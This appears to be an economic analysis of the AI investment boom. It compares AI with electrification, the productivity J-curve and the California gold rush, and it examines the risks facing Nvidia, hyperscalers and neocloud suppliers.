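More recent work challenges the idea that manufacturers needed decades to learn how to use electricity. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) studied industries in large urban American counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap power long before others. Places near rivers may also have had other advantages, so rather than simply comparing counties, they compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, and tested whether the productivity gap between them grew faster within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

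By 1920, value added per worker had grown about 10% more in counties near hydropower, and the effect was already visible by 1900. Factories there also changed their mix of workers and bought more equipment within about ten years. A national comparison of industries that ignored geography showed the familiar long delay. Some of the gain in value added per worker presumably came from the extra equipment, so the result does not directly contradict the slow growth in total factor productivity. But it suggests that cost and access held back much of the country, while manufacturers with cheap power reorganised fairly quickly.

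Distance doesn't limit AI customers as it limited electricity customers who lived too far from a dam, since anyone with an internet connection can use the same models. But AI suits some tasks far better than others. If the parallel holds, large gains should appear within a few years in the work where AI is cheap and reliable, even while the national average hardly moves.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

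In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies were buying computers in huge numbers while productivity growth was slowing. The economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have written the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s and slowed again about a decade later.

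Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer a general explanation based on what statisticians count. A company that adopts a new technology buys equipment, which the accounts record as investment. It also retrains staff, rewrites procedures and works out which tasks to hand over to the technology. This work creates lasting value, but the accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary running cost.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. It adopts AI, and for two years ten of them reorganise the business instead of making goods. Sales fall to $9 million a year, so measured productivity falls 10%. But the company is also building $1 million of know-how a year, so its true output has not changed. In the third year all 100 workers make goods again and output rises to $11 million. Measured productivity is then 10% above its starting point, but part of that gain is the return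 on the $2 million of know-how. If a normal return, including an allowance for wear, is 20% a year, that part is $400,000, and the true gain is $600,000, or 6%.

| | Before | Each year of reorganising | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $10.0m | $9.0m | $11.0m |
| Uncounted know-how built | – | $1.0m | – |
| Measured productivity against the start | – | −10% | +10% |
| True productivity against the start | – | 0% | +6% |

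Measured productivity dips and then climbs past the true figure, roughly tracing a letter J. For growth rates across an economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula, which for a single type of equipment is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment, and λ is what that unit is worth once it is in use, including the know-how around it. If λ/z is 3, every dollar of equipment comes with two dollars of uncounted investment. The term zI/Y is the share of output spent on equipment, g_I is the growth rate of that spending, and g_K is the growth rate of the total stock of equipment. With a ratio of 3, a spending share of 1%, spending growth of 50% a year and stock growth of 30% a year, the formula gives 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, so official figures understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. If the share later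 rises to 3% while spending growth slows to 5% and stock growth to 15%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.6 points a year. The error disappears once the two growth rates match, even if firms keep investing in know-how.

In this theory, the companies that use AI do the hidden spending. Official figures already count data centres as investment, so the J-curve gives no reason to think the figures overlook the money that Amazon or Alphabet spends on chips.

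Nobody can observe λ directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. When a company's market value far exceeds its recorded assets, they treat some of the difference as evidence of unrecorded assets. In their regressions, a dollar of accumulated research spending is associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of market value, depending on what else they control for. The method assumes that the market values companies correctly. In a bubble, it would count investors' excitement as hidden capital, which an analyst could then cite to explain away disappointing productivity. This is a serious weakness for AI, because the sellers' own claims help set share prices.

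In a later version of the paper, adjusting for these hidden assets associated with older technology puts American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. According to the theory, the gap should eventually close as firms collect the returns on their know-how, but it widened over those thirteen years. This may be because companies kept investing heavily in new software, or because some of the assets never existed.

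In the 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much hidden investment alongside AI would explain the slowdown in American growth after the financial crisis. The missing output was $107 billion in 2017, and companies' recorded investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so each recorded dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment beside it. They thought that plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

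### When a delay becomes an excuse

A delay can explain why a valuable technology has not yet raised productivity, but weak productivity figures alone cannot at first distinguish it from a technology that never will. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged a rival explanation for weak growth, that the promise of the new technology was unfounded, and they associated this view with the economist Robert Gordon.

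Electricity is also a biased example, because people remember it for succeeding and tend to forget technologies that disappointed after decades. The comparison doesn't show when AI's gains will arrive either, because that depends on the starting date. David counted from 1881, when the first central power stations opened. If ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was AI's equivalent, AI is now in 1885, the year Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower. If the equivalent was neural networks' 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, AI is in 1895, and the big gains are ten years closer.

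In the meantime, the history suggests that strong gains among some early users are probably the best sign of a useful technology. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was an enthusiast and the reports were not a random sample, but Fiszbein and colleagues' census data support the same conclusion. Such cases should appear early, and customers rather than suppliers should be able to document them in their own output.

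The factory history and the J-curve also imply that companies that reorganise around AI should pull ahead of those that merely buy it. Researchers can test this by comparing firms in the same industry. If companies that have spent several years retraining staff and redesigning their work do no better than the rest, the claim that the gains are coming becomes much harder to defend. Rising sales are weaker evidence because a fad also produces them, particularly where suppliers help to finance their customers. Renewals at full price after a long trial are better evidence than rising sales.

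Even if the gains eventually arrive, a delay could be expensive for those who pay for the equipment. A factory building from 1900 could stay in use until better motors were available, but Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so most of those it bought in 2026 will be near the end of their accounting lives by 2032. If AI followed electricity's timetable, many of today's data centres could lose money even if AI turned out to be a profound technology.

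### Whether AI can shorten its own delay

David did not expect computers to follow the dynamo exactly. He pointed out that owners can redesign a factory when the building wears out and has to be replaced, but a company's files and routines never physically wear out. That would make the delay longer for computers, and AI depends on the same files and routines.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect organisations to set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separated the invention of AI methods, the building of products and people's adoption of those products. They argued that each step has its own speed limit and that the large economic effects would take decades. They also call electricity a normal technology, so the word is not meant as an insult to AI.

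In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They criticise people who end their analysis there, and think it more useful to ask whether better institutions could make testing faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulation. They therefore regard the delay as partly a matter of choice, which is more hopeful than simply predicting slow change.

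The opposing view is that AI differs from every earlier general-purpose technology because it can do some of the reorganising itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI may also improve its own successors. Several heads of AI companies expect very rapid change. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", though he doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it well. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people who have invested in AI have a similar motive to believe the opposite.

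The disagreement is partly about which delays are due to intellectual work. Engineers took decades to learn how to design electric factories, and AI could plausibly speed up work of that kind. It can do less to shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for three years, or to persuade a hospital board that does not want the legal liability. Self-improving AI is a further uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for it, and in their first trials expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote on open-ended research tasks. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, and results of this kind can quickly become outdated.

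If AI can install itself, companies will need less hidden spending for each dollar of equipment. In the formula, λ/z would fall towards 1, the early dip would be shallow, and gains would appear within a few years. Executives who expect this cannot also use electricity's long delay to explain why gains have not arrived. Software companies are a good place to check, because AI already writes much of their code and they can reorganise without a new building or a regulator's approval.

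## What miners and merchants earned in the California gold rush

The picks-and-shovels argument relies on the story that most miners in the California gold rush went home with little while the people who sold them shovels got rich. Research by economists and historians largely confirms the part about miners. The part about merchants is partly true, but the famous examples are weak and the evidence includes many people who didn't sell shovels.

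### What the miners found

In January 1848, James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. Miners that year took an average of about $20 of gold a day from the streams, while a skilled craftsman in the eastern United States earned $1.50 for twelve hours' work, according to the essay collection *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999). President Polk confirmed the rumours in December, and a huge migration followed. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) estimates that about 3.1% of all American-born men aged 20 to 40 were in California by the end of 1850.

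The average daily find fell as more miners arrived, to $8 by 1851 according to the Oakland Museum of California. The other figures here come from an essay by Daniel Cornford in Rawls and Orsi's book, and the later ones include the pay of men who worked for mining companies.

| Year | Miner's average daily earnings |
|---|---|
| 1848 | $20 |
| 1850 | $10 |
| 1851 | $8 |
| 1853 | $5 |
| Late 1850s | $3 |

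These estimates are rough, but they approximately match the total output. About 6,000 miners had obtained $10 million of gold by the end of 1848, or nearly $1,700 each. In 1851, some 100,000 miners obtained a little over $80 million, or about $800 each. At the daily averages for those years, a miner would have needed 83 days to dig that much in 1848 and 100 days in 1851, which is plausible because rain and snow closed the northern mines for much of the year.

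Even $800 was more than an eastern craftsman would have earned in 300 days. But a loaf of bread that cost five cents in the East sold for 50 to 75 cents in California, and an onion could cost a dollar. Miners also had to pay a fare of $100 to $300 to travel by way of Panama, according to *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000), and they lost weeks or months of earnings during the trip.

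Miners had no way to keep newcomers out. The federal government neither charged for the gold nor controlled access to it, so miners wrote their own rules, district by district. Clay and Wright collected 147 of these codes and found that the early ones nearly always limited the size of a claim and usually required the holder to keep working it. If he stopped, someone else could legitimately take it over. These rules were fair to latecomers, but they meant each new arrival reduced what the others could expect to find. Once the easy surface gold was gone, mining required dams, tunnels and machinery, and many independent miners became employees.

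The historian Oscar Lewis estimated that fewer than one gold seeker in twenty returned home richer than when he left. His estimate fits the other figures.

### What the censuses show

The best evidence on both miners and everyone else comes from *Migrating to Riches?* (Clay and Jones, 2008). It found that the economic gains from going to California were generally small or even zero for miners, and large for people in other work. The study combined data from the 1850 and 1852 California censuses with a public sample of the 1850 national census. It also found that a man's age, his literacy and the distance from his home state to California affected whether he went.

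Census data is much better evidence than a list of rich merchants, because census takers also recorded the people nobody remembers. However, the 1850 records for San Francisco, where many merchants lived, are lost, according to Ancestry, a genealogy company, although the 1852 census helps to fill the gap. Neither census could count people who had already left, and Clay and Wright note that total arrivals may have been 50% larger than the population recorded in 1852. The miners who stayed would look more successful than the typical miner if disappointed miners left first, and less successful if lucky miners took their gold home.

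A census also records a person's occupation at only one moment. A miner who struck gold might open a hotel, and a bankrupt shopkeeper might start mining. The census would then count the successful man as a nonminer and the failed one as a miner, which would exaggerate the advantage of staying out of the mines.

Later figures from two mining towns, Grass Valley and Nevada City, are consistent with Clay and Jones's findings. According to Cornford, only one miner in ten there reported owning any property in the 1860 census, while half of the businessmen reported more than $1,000 worth. But few people stayed in these towns for long. Only 3% of the miners in the 1850 census were still there ten years later, and the businessmen counted in 1860 were probably the ones whose businesses had lasted.

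### Who the nonminers were

The word "nonminers" covers many occupations besides shopkeeping. Miners made up 62% of California's recorded population in 1850 and 22% in 1860. The rest included carpenters, clerks, teamsters who drove the supply wagons, bankers, lawyers, farmers and cooks. About two thirds of the employed women in Grass Valley and Nevada City looked after boarders. Laundry reportedly became so expensive in San Francisco that people sent their washing to Hawaii or China.

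Many of these people sold only their labour, and for a few years it was worth a great deal. Margo estimated wages from 5,753 records of what the US Army paid civilians at its California forts, adjusting for location, season, type of job and changes in prices. Between the winter of 1847–48 and 1849, the real wages of common labourers rose by about 615%. From the spring of 1848 to 1849, the real wages of skilled craftsmen rose by 259% and those of clerks by 189%. Margo had only wholesale prices and no figures for rent, so the true gains were probably smaller, but still very large.

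Margo explains the rise in wages with a model. When gold is easy to find, workers leave their jobs to dig, so to keep a carpenter, an employer has to pay about what he could expect to earn as a miner. Miners also spend their gold locally, which raises demand for carpenters. Then newcomers arrive, the gold per person falls, and wages come down. In California, wages fell abruptly in 1852 but stayed well above their level before the rush.

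So some of the large gains that Clay and Jones found probably went to employees with no shop, stock or debts. A cook's high wages in 1849 are good evidence that it paid to avoid digging, but weak evidence about whether it paid to buy a large stock of shovels to sell.

### Samuel Brannan

Samuel Brannan is the merchant who best fits the story. He had a store at Sutter's Fort, near the gold fields, and published a San Francisco newspaper, the *California Star*. When the city's two papers reported the discovery in March 1848, few people took much notice. Brannan then bought up everything he thought miners would need, and in May he went to San Francisco and publicised the gold in the streets. By the end of July, 2,000 copies of a special edition of the *Star* had reached Missouri. Brannan stood to profit from a boom, but he was right about the gold. People who followed his advice at once arrived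 in the best year to dig, while those who came two or three years later did much worse.

Accounts of Samuel Brannan's income differ widely. FoundSF's *Samuel Brannan* puts his earnings at $36,000 in the first nine weeks. A miner who found $20 a day, six days a week, would have made $1,080 in that time. The Irish Times' *The Irish-American who became the first millionaire west of the Mississippi* gives $150,000 a month at the height of the rush. Shmoop's *Economy in California Gold Rush*, a study guide, puts his sales at more than $5,000 a day, or more than $150,000 over thirty days. The Irish Times figure may therefore be his sales before subtracting the cost of the goods.

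Brannan put much of the money into land and other ventures. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which he had belonged, attributes his ruin to bad investments and an 1870 divorce settlement that gave his wife half his estate. In 1887 he was selling pencils door to door to pay for a trip to San Francisco, according to the Sausalito Historical Society's *California's First Millionaire* (2023). He died two years later and left his children a few dollars each. His losses came long after the rush, so they don't show that selling to miners was a bad business.

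### Levi Strauss

Levi Strauss is probably the most famous merchant of the gold rush, and the usual story about him is wrong. Moneywise, a personal finance site, says he went from camp to camp selling to miners, then put his profits into denim trousers as the rush ended. It calls the principle "a great investing framework".

Tracey Panek, the historian employed by Levi Strauss & Co., has corrected the legend. Strauss reached San Francisco in 1853, the year after California's gold production peaked, to open a wholesale business selling cloth, clothing and similar goods. He was never a tailor. Panek (2024) explains in *The Truth — and Exaggerations — of LS&Co* that the riveted trousers were the idea of Jacob Davis, a tailor in Reno, Nevada, who bought supplies from Strauss. A woman had asked Davis for work trousers for her husband, and he strengthened them with the rivets he used on horse blankets.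 Davis wrote to the company in 1872, and together they obtained a patent on 20 May 1873, 25 years after Marshall's discovery. Panek relies on documents from patent lawsuits, and her employer would presumably have preferred to keep the legend. Time printed a version of the legend in 1950 and has since published the correction.

Strauss built a successful business in a state that gold had filled with people. But he profited from decades of growth in California, including its farms and towns, and the product that made him famous came after the rush. Two other men whom Rawls names among those who prospered, John Studebaker and Philip Armour, made most of their money later, from wagons and meat-packing in the Midwest.

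### The merchants nobody remembers

There appears to be no reliable count of how many merchants failed, but slow shipping and high interest rates made the business risky. Early in the rush, most goods came by sea, and a ship from New York took five months or more to sail around Cape Horn. In February 1850, the San Francisco banker James King of William wrote that good borrowers were paying 10 to 12.5% interest a month. A merchant who borrowed $10,000 at 10% a month to buy goods in New York would have owed at least $15,000 by the time they arrived. If several other merchants had ordered the same goods, he could lose everything even in the middle of a boom. Margo's price index fell suddenly in 1851 and recovered in 1852, so a year's difference in timing could matter a great deal.

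Competition also reduced the margins of sellers who stayed in business. Miners needed to turn gold dust into money, and King bought it and shipped it to the US Mint in Philadelphia. Tiemann (2021), in *Discounting gold*, a history of the period's bankers, reports that King valued a shipment at $16.25 an ounce in September 1850, when San Francisco bankers typically got $17.50 to $17.70 back from the Mint. That left $1.25 to $1.45 an ounce to cover freight, insurance and profit. In March 1851 a group of bankers agreed to pay $17 for clean dust and soon raised this to $17.40, which left only 10 to 30 cents. Two of the biggest gold shippers, Adams & Co. and Page, Bacon & Co., closed in the banking panic of 1855.

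Merchants could do well while most of their customers failed, but they knew they needed new miners to keep arriving. In 1850 California imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners, and about 10,000 Mexicans left. Merchants who had lost customers protested, and the legislature repealed the tax the next year.

People who tell the shovel story usually compare the average miner with the most successful merchant. This is survivorship bias, or judging a group by the members who lasted long enough to be remembered. Strauss's company still exists and employs a historian, while a shopkeeper who went bankrupt in 1851 left few records.

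Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty merchants each put $5,000 into a store. One ends up with $200,000, four end up with $10,000 each, and fifteen lose everything. Together they have turned $100,000 into $240,000, a large average gain, although three quarters of them were ruined. A large average gain therefore doesn't show that a business is safe, and the picks-and-shovels argument is supposed to be about safety.

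### Where the saying came from

Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, thinks the advice to sell shovels in a gold rush is wrongly attributed to Mark Twain. He found no link to Twain before 1982, more than seventy years after Twain's death. *When everybody is digging for gold* (O'Toole, 2021) reports a version of the story from 1876, when a London religious magazine described Walter Powell, a Melbourne shopkeeper who stayed at his store when gold emptied the city, sold shovels and pickaxes at high prices, "and so he suddenly grew rich". This account is about Australia, not California, and comes from an admiring biographical sketch, so it is hardly a neutral source on Powell's business results.

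O'Toole traced the phrase's use as a comparison back to August 1977, when a Florida newspaper quoted a man who thought selling do-it-yourself divorce kits was "like selling picks and shovels at a gold rush". The maxim followed in April 1981, when the investment manager Gavin Dobson told a Kentucky newspaper that when everyone is digging, "we like to be (invested) in the pick-and-shovel business". Older examples may turn up, but the maxim seems to come from modern finance rather than the gold fields.

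Dobson was talking about buying shares in suppliers, not running a store. Brannan owned his store, set his own prices and knew about the gold before most of his customers did. An investor who buys shares after everyone has noticed the boom has none of those advantages, and may pay a price that already reflects expectations of years of high profits. The California evidence shows that people outside the mines did better on average than miners, at least in the early years, but it doesn't include what outside investors in the stores earned. Whether the logic applies to AI suppliers depends on how their customers pay and how easily competitors can enter.

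## When selling to a rush is safer than joining it

Investors make the picks-and-shovels argument about AI mostly to other investors. In 2023, after Nvidia surprised the stock market with a very high sales forecast, IBKR Campus, the broker Interactive Brokers' site, described the company as selling shovels "first to the cryptocurrency gold rush, now to the AI gold rush". The article argued that investors could set aside whether AI would live up to its promise, because suppliers would benefit as long as companies were willing to spend on it. In July 2026, Investment Week's *AI 'most consequential economic event' as spotlight shifts to infrastructure* reported fund managers' view that investing in AI's supply chain may be easier and more lucrative than investing in AI itself.

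Some advisers now apply the argument further up the supply chain. In *The picks and shovels of AI buildout*, written for the research firm Edison, Shah says investors have already bid up Nvidia, TSMC and the other famous names. He recommends looking at companies that supply the suppliers, such as steel fabricators, cable makers and owners of land with a grid connection. Two of the companies he discusses, Severfield and Nabaltec, are Edison's clients, according to a note under the article. Shah admits that a slowdown in spending by hyperscalers could hit these smaller firms harder than the famous ones.

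People who work for infrastructure sellers seem to use the comparison much less. At a 2026 event, the computer scientist David Patterson asked Bill Dally of Nvidia and Norm Jouppi of Google who the prospectors and pickaxe sellers were in today's boom. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), Dally suggested that the prospectors were entrepreneurs finding new uses for AI, while companies like Google and Nvidia provided the infrastructure. He did not call Nvidia a pickaxe seller, at least in the museum's summary.

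Dally also contrasted AI with the supercomputing boom of the 1990s, when many start-ups built their businesses on markets that never fully appeared. He argued that AI already creates value across industries and that demand for computing is "insatiable". This description suits Nvidia, as a seller, much better than the gold-rush analogy. The shovel argument appeals to investors because investing in a supplier protects them if most of its customers fail, but a company can hardly tell its customers that most of them will fail. Huang's term "factory" implies that the buyer will profit, and "infrastructure" suggests roads and power lines, which a country needs whichever firms use them. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that "the AI infrastructure buildout is at full steam". Nvidia may use these words simply because it considers them more accurate.

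### What the argument assumes

A shovel merchant is safer than a miner only if certain things are true of the merchant's business:

- Customers pay before anyone knows whether they will succeed.
- There are many customers, so the failure of one does little damage.
- The merchant holds little stock and has promised to buy little in advance.
- The merchant has no loans to customers or shares in their mines.
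- Few other merchants can sell the same thing.

Nvidia, the hyperscalers and the neoclouds all sell to the AI rush, but they meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Getting paid early

Nvidia comes closest to being paid before the outcome is known, but its customers are taking longer to pay. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, they took an average of 60 days in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 in the previous quarter, and owed the company $63.1 billion. Cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion, although revenue rose 18%. Nvidia attributed the fall to taxes and working capital, which includes cash tied up in unpaid bills and inventory.

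Nvidia attributed the longer wait to large agreements with certain investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) instead interprets it as a way to fund buyers outside the hyperscalers. Nvidia's account is probably more reliable about who received the longer terms, since misleading investors about that would be a serious legal risk. Either way, 60 days is very short compared with the six years over which Alphabet spreads the cost of a server.

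Hyperscalers and neoclouds are more like someone who builds a mill and charges miners by the load than a merchant who sells shovels. The mill's owner needs the miners to keep digging for years.

Long contracts reduce this risk. *AI需求仍在狂飙* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth more than $180 billion with several cloud providers. They cover 2.6 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, measured by the electric power it draws, with delivery running to 2028. These contracts give the providers a claim on Anthropic's future revenue, but a customer that runs out of money can't pay, so the providers still depend on how the customer's business turns out.

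### Many customers or a few

Thousands of miners bought supplies in the California gold rush, so no single miner mattered much to a merchant, but Nvidia's sales depend on far fewer buyers. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026), citing the company's regulatory filing, reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's sales in the six months to July 2026, or about $78 billion between them. Nvidia did not name them, and a direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for several cloud companies, so the figures don't show exactly who ends up with the chips.

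In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre sales, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The remaining $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had presented its spread of buyers as a strength, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…* People worried about a bubble had feared that a few big companies were buying nearly everything.

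The two categories overlap more than they appear to. Nvidia's commentary for the July quarter lists hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds among the sources of demand in the second category. When Microsoft runs short of capacity and rents from a neocloud, Nvidia counts the neocloud's chip purchases outside the hyperscale total. If Microsoft cut its spending, both categories would shrink.

A headline in 华尔街见闻 put the contracts of Nscale, a neocloud, at $103 billion, with Microsoft and Anthropic supplying 85% of the total. A shopkeeper in a gold rush can spread risk across many miners, but Nscale depends largely on how well two companies do, and both could turn to other suppliers.

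AI developers connect the whole supply chain in a similar way. Anthropic rents from several clouds, so if its sales disappointed, those clouds would all be in trouble at once and would probably all order fewer chips. Demand seems to have broadened recently. In its August announcement, Nvidia said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas now several leading developers were expanding in parallel. Nvidia meant this as good news, but was also acknowledging that demand had recently depended on a single company.

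Hyperscalers are probably safer than their suppliers. They have huge numbers of ordinary customers who store files and run websites, and most of those customers would stay if an AI developer went bankrupt. Their new AI data centres are more exposed, because a few developers rent so much of the AI capacity.

### Stock and promises to buy

A merchant who orders shovels only after miners have paid for them can't be left with unsold stock. Nvidia used to be closer to that position than it is today. Its chips take months to make, and it now reserves parts, memory and factory space years ahead. The table compares these supply commitments with sales.

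| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion (reported) | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

The 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's commentary, and Nvidia may have defined the category slightly differently then. The latest figure comes from secwatch.observer, and Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives the same number in its headline. Revenue doubled over the year, while commitments rose nearly eightfold, mainly because of memory.

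Nvidia's reason for reserving parts early is that it can't make enough to meet demand. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reports that in August Kress forecast growth of roughly 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, a figure she has since raised, and said supply was limiting it. She said customers' own forecasts pointed to sales doubling. If that is right, having too few parts is riskier than having too many, and reserving them early is prudent. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also made deals with six suppliers to reserve chip packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply arriving in 2027 and 2028.

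Customers' forecasts are weaker evidence of demand than orders they have paid for. Buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need, or ask several suppliers at once, and cancel the surplus when supplies improve. Nvidia can see this risk better than outsiders, but it may not be able to tell which forecasts are padded.

When Nvidia promises to buy memory for several years, it takes over some of the risk that the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would otherwise bear if demand dropped. The safest shovel seller may therefore be one with a binding order from a rich customer. Shah's smaller upstream companies are in a weaker position if they only expect that data centres will need cables and have no such orders.

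Unsold stock has already cost Nvidia money. According to Game Industry Library (2025), a summary of the company's quarterly report, Nvidia set aside $3.6 billion against inventory in the nine months to October 2025, compared with $876 million a year earlier. Much of this was for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, after the US government restricted exports of it. The loss was manageable for a company of Nvidia's size, but it shows that a seller can be left with stock even while demand for AI is booming, for reasons unrelated to whether its customers profit from AI.

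Hyperscalers own the servers they rent out, and a data centre with no tenants still costs money. Google and Amazon could use some idle machines for their own products, such as search or online shopping. A neocloud with no large business of its own would have to cut its prices until someone rented its idle machines.

### Stakes in customers, and rivals among them

Nvidia helps finance some of its customers. Tunguz counts $101 billion of Nvidia shareholdings in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations related to customers' data centres, nearly all of it for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. It explained that many AI clouds and model makers "are growing faster than their balance sheets" can support. A merchant who lends a miner money for a shovel shares the miner's risk. The large clouds that have invested in AI developers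 are in a similar position.

The other difference from 1849 is competition from customers. Miners rarely made their own shovels, but several of Nvidia's biggest customers, including Google, design their own chips. Even so, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Google Cloud was among the first five clouds to run Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin.

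Nvidia's high margin gives its customers a strong reason to keep trying to make their own chips. At a gross margin of 75%, a customer pays four times what the hardware costs Nvidia to make. A cloud company that spent twice as much as Nvidia to make an equivalent chip would still pay only half of Nvidia's price, before counting the cost of design. But a good chip is not enough. Dally told the museum audience that "the product is the whole system", including the networking, software, power supply and cooling. Both he and Jouppi thought that experience of running such systems at scale gave large companies an advantage over newcomers. That advantage protects Nvidia from start-ups, but much less from Google, which also runs such systems at scale.

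Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's advance purchases of parts deny rivals enough manufacturing capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. The article also reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable before he left his job in November. Nvidia keeps competitors away partly by giving up a merchant's freedom to stop buying. It also lends its credit to smaller companies, which brings in more buyers but leaves Nvidia worse off if they fail.

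Neoclouds probably have the least protection from rivals. They and the hyperscalers rent out the same Nvidia chips, so a customer can switch fairly easily once its contract ends. Early access to power and land helps neoclouds for now, because a competitor may have to wait years for a grid connection.

### How many sales a supplier needs

Suppose a seller charges 100 for a unit that costs it 25 to make, a gross margin of 75%. If it buys parts only after a customer orders, it can't lose money on a sale, even if it halves the price. If it sells few units, it just earns little.

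Now suppose the seller has promised to buy parts for 120 units, at a total cost of 3,000, and can't cancel. If it sells all 120 at the full price of 100, it takes in 12,000 and makes 9,000. It has to sell at least 30 units to avoid a loss, or 60 if the price halves. If it has also lent customers 2,000 and they never repay it, it has to recover 5,000, which takes 50 units at full price or 100 at half price.

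| Situation | Money to recover | Break-even at a price of 100 | Break-even at a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys parts only after an order | none in advance | 0 units | 0 units |
| Has committed to parts for 120 units | 3,000 | 30 units | 60 units |
| Has also lost 2,000 in loans | 5,000 | 50 units | 100 units |

The example leaves out research, salaries and the chance of reselling spare parts. It also treats a price collapse and unpaid loans as independent, which they usually aren't. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, both would happen about one time in a hundred. But a slump in demand for AI would cut prices and bankrupt borrowers together, so the chance of both could be much closer to one in ten. Checking each risk separately can therefore make a seller look much safer than it is.

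This seller's main protection is its high margin. Google Cloud's operating margin is about 36%, so on average it spends 64 to earn 100. A seller with those costs that committed in advance to 120 units would have to recover 7,680. It would need to sell 77 units at full price, and at half price it would lose money even if it sold all 120. This example overstates the risk to a cloud company, which can save electricity and delay hiring when demand falls. But it helps to explain why the same fall in prices could be a minor problem for Nvidia and a disaster for a heavily indebted neocloud.

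Nvidia's actual commitments are large, but its sales still cover them comfortably. In August, Nvidia reported that $88 billion of the supply commitments it held in late July would fall due in the fiscal year ending in January 2029. Running costs at the rate it forecasts for the current quarter would add about $44 billion. At its latest pace, Nvidia sells about $463 billion a year, so its sales would have to fall by roughly 70% before they failed to cover both. Even if all the commitments it has reportedly added since July came due in the same year, sales would have to fall by nearly half.

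These sums ignore the guarantees to customers and any stock Nvidia already holds, and they assume that commitments stop growing. They suggest that an ordinary slowdown would hurt profits badly but wouldn't threaten the company's survival. Nvidia also forecasts that its gross margin will fall from 74.8% to between 71 and 72% this quarter, which would leave it slightly less room to absorb a slowdown.

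### A safe business and a safe share

A supplier can remain a good business while its shareholders lose money, because their return depends on the price they paid. Suppose a company earns $10 a share, and during a boom an investor pays $400 a share, or 40 times earnings. Over five years the company doubles its earnings to $20 a share, but by then the boom is over and investors will pay only 15 times earnings, so the share is worth $300. The investor has lost 25%, while someone who had paid $200 would be up 50%.

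This has happened to sellers of internet equipment and services. The IBKR Campus article that recommended thinking of Nvidia as a seller of shovels also pointed out that shares in Cisco, which made much of the internet's networking equipment, and Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of web pages, both peaked in early 2000. Cisco's shares took about 20 years to pass that peak, and Akamai's still hadn't by 2023. Both companies survived, and the internet changed the world about as much as its promoters had predicted. The article added that Nvidia's shares were far less expensive in 2023 than Cisco's and Akamai's had been.

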